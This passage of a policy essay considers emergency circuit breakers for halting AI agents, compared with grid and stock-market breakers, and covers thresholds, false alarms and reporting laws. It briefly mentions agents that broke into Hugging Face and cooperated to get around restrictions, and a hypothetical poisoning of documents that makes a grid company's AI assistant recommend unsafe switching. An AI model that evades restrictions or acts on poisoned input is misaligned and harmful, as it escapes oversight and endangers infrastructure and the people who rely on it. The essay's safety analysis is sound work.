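| 0: at most one data centre | Automatic shutdown, isolation, checks by people | Closer monitoring, isolation, AI that counters the system |
| 1: significant restrictions | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks | Network shutdowns, cutting off computing power |
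| 2: widespread shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down electricity and production despite catastrophic side effects |

The stop controls that companies such as Google have built for their own agents belong in class 0. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic stops are generally unsuitable for class 2 because a false alarm could itself be catastrophic.

Somebody has to know whether an incident is accidental or adversarial before choosing a response. Resetting a circuit breaker quickly is right after an accident but dangerous if an opponent is waiting for the reset. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework and acknowledges that it doesn't explain how to tell the two kinds of incident apart. The distinction can be unclear, as it was with the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026. They were pursuing a test they had been given, which looks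 like an accident, but they also cooperated to get around restrictions, which looks adversarial.

Research from RAND, a policy institute, deals more with the steps that Gruetzemacher leaves out. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no agreement on the best warning signs and no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly.

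Gruetzemacher says that circuit breakers can be designed and deployed now with little political difficulty, because grids and markets already have them. If Somani and colleagues are right, the harder problem is working out when the breakers should operate, which nobody has yet done.

### Where the analogy fails

Grid operators and exchanges have things that AI companies so far lack.

| | Power grid | US share market | AI agents in many companies |
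|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a stop | Frequency, voltage or current | Fall in the S&P 500 | No agreed measure |
| Why the threshold signals danger | Physics | Experience of past crashes | Too few cases to know |
| Who can stop it | Relays and grid operators, under common rules | Exchanges, under rules approved by a regulator | Each company, for its own agents |
| How it restarts | In a planned order, over hours | After a fixed time | No common procedure |

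Even an agreed measure can fail to stop a new kind of failure, as load shedding did in Spain. Under the European scale for classifying grid incidents, the high voltage that caused the Spanish blackout did not count as a violation, because it did not last 30 seconds. The voltage was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, according to an extract from the final report in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026).

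#### What to measure

The number of actions per minute is an obvious trigger for stopping AI agents, because computers can count it instantly. But agents also act quickly in a real emergency, so a threshold might stop thousands of useful repairs during a large outage. The error rate reflects harm more directly, but only if the agents' errors are visible. Other possible triggers include spending, new connections between companies and the number of organisations reporting the same fault. No single measure describes the whole system the way frequency describes a power grid.

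A dangerous action can also look normal to everyone involved. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at Australia's national science agency, describes a hypothetical attacker who alters documents that a grid company's AI assistant relies on. The assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and a tired operator accepts it. Other tools then reuse the same wrong information. No unusual activity would reveal the failure until the grid itself was in trouble.

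False alarms are also hard to avoid when the event is rare. Suppose a monitor checks once a minute for a dangerous cascade that happens once a year. It makes 525,600 checks a year, so if only one check in 100,000 gave a false alarm, there would be about five needless halts for each necessary one.

Agents might create a magnet effect too. If a company knows that its agents will lose access when a shared measure reaches a threshold, it has a reason to let them finish as much as possible before that happens. Regulators could reduce this incentive by making the first halt very short, like the five-second pause in 2010.

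#### Who would set the threshold

Existing AI laws mostly require reports after an incident. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compare the deadlines:

- The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- California's law allows 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
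- New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents.

The shortest of these is about 1,000 times as long as the Iberian collapse. Reports can help a government coordinate the recovery and improve the rules, but they can't stop a fast cascade. These laws and codes also require developers to set thresholds for what a model is capable of doing, such as helping someone make a weapon, whereas a circuit breaker would need thresholds for what thousands of running agents are doing at that moment. China's guidelines come somewhat closer, since they define four levels of severity and recommend automatic real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

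A company that supplies a model to many customers could probably halt more agents at once than any regulator, by refusing the agents' requests. This wouldn't stop agents that use models running on customers' own machines. If the refusals made customers' software switch automatically to a second supplier, that supplier might also receive twice its usual load within seconds and fail as well.

Stopping a failure at the border between organisations requires less agreement between them. The relays on the French border measured only their own lines and didn't need confirmation from anyone in Spain. Similarly, a bank could cut off outside agents when their requests to its systems become abnormal.

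But the Spanish power plants also acted on local readings, and their disconnections brought down the grid. The rest of Europe could run without Spain and Portugal, but Spain's grid couldn't run without those plants. An organisation should therefore find out whether the systems on both sides can keep working without each other before it installs an automatic disconnection. Gruetzemacher wants a circuit breaker to disconnect by default if it is itself compromised, which is safe only where both systems can keep working separately.

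#### What a false alarm would cost

Gruetzemacher suggests acting when the damage from an incident reaches roughly the damage that containment would do. Under this rule, the authorities would act too late if the damage is growing fast. Suppose a halt would cost $32 million and takes five minutes to work, while the damage doubles every minute. If the authorities wait until the damage reaches $32 million, it will pass $1 billion before the halt takes effect. To hold it to $32 million, they would have to act at $1 million, when the incident might still turn out to be harmless. A faster halt would allow a higher threshold, and so fewer false alarms.

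Disconnecting systems as a precaution can itself disrupt services. When the WannaCry malware spread through English hospitals in May 2017, it infected 34 health trusts. Britain's National Audit Office found that another 46 escaped infection but still had disruption, in some cases because they had shut down e-mail and other systems as a precaution. Some of these shutdowns may have prevented infections.

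The harm from halting AI agents depends on what replaces them. If agents check card payments for fraud on a network that handles 10,000 payments a minute, a 15-minute halt with no replacement leaves 150,000 payments blocked or unchecked. A simple fixed rule could instead approve small payments and hold large ones. Hospital staff might manage appointments on paper for an hour, but they couldn't safely go a minute without the software that controls a patient's ventilator.

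A halt would therefore do less harm if it withdrew the agents' permission to make changes and left the services running. Each hospital or payment company would need a fallback that works without the agents, and would have to practise switching to it and bringing the agents back.
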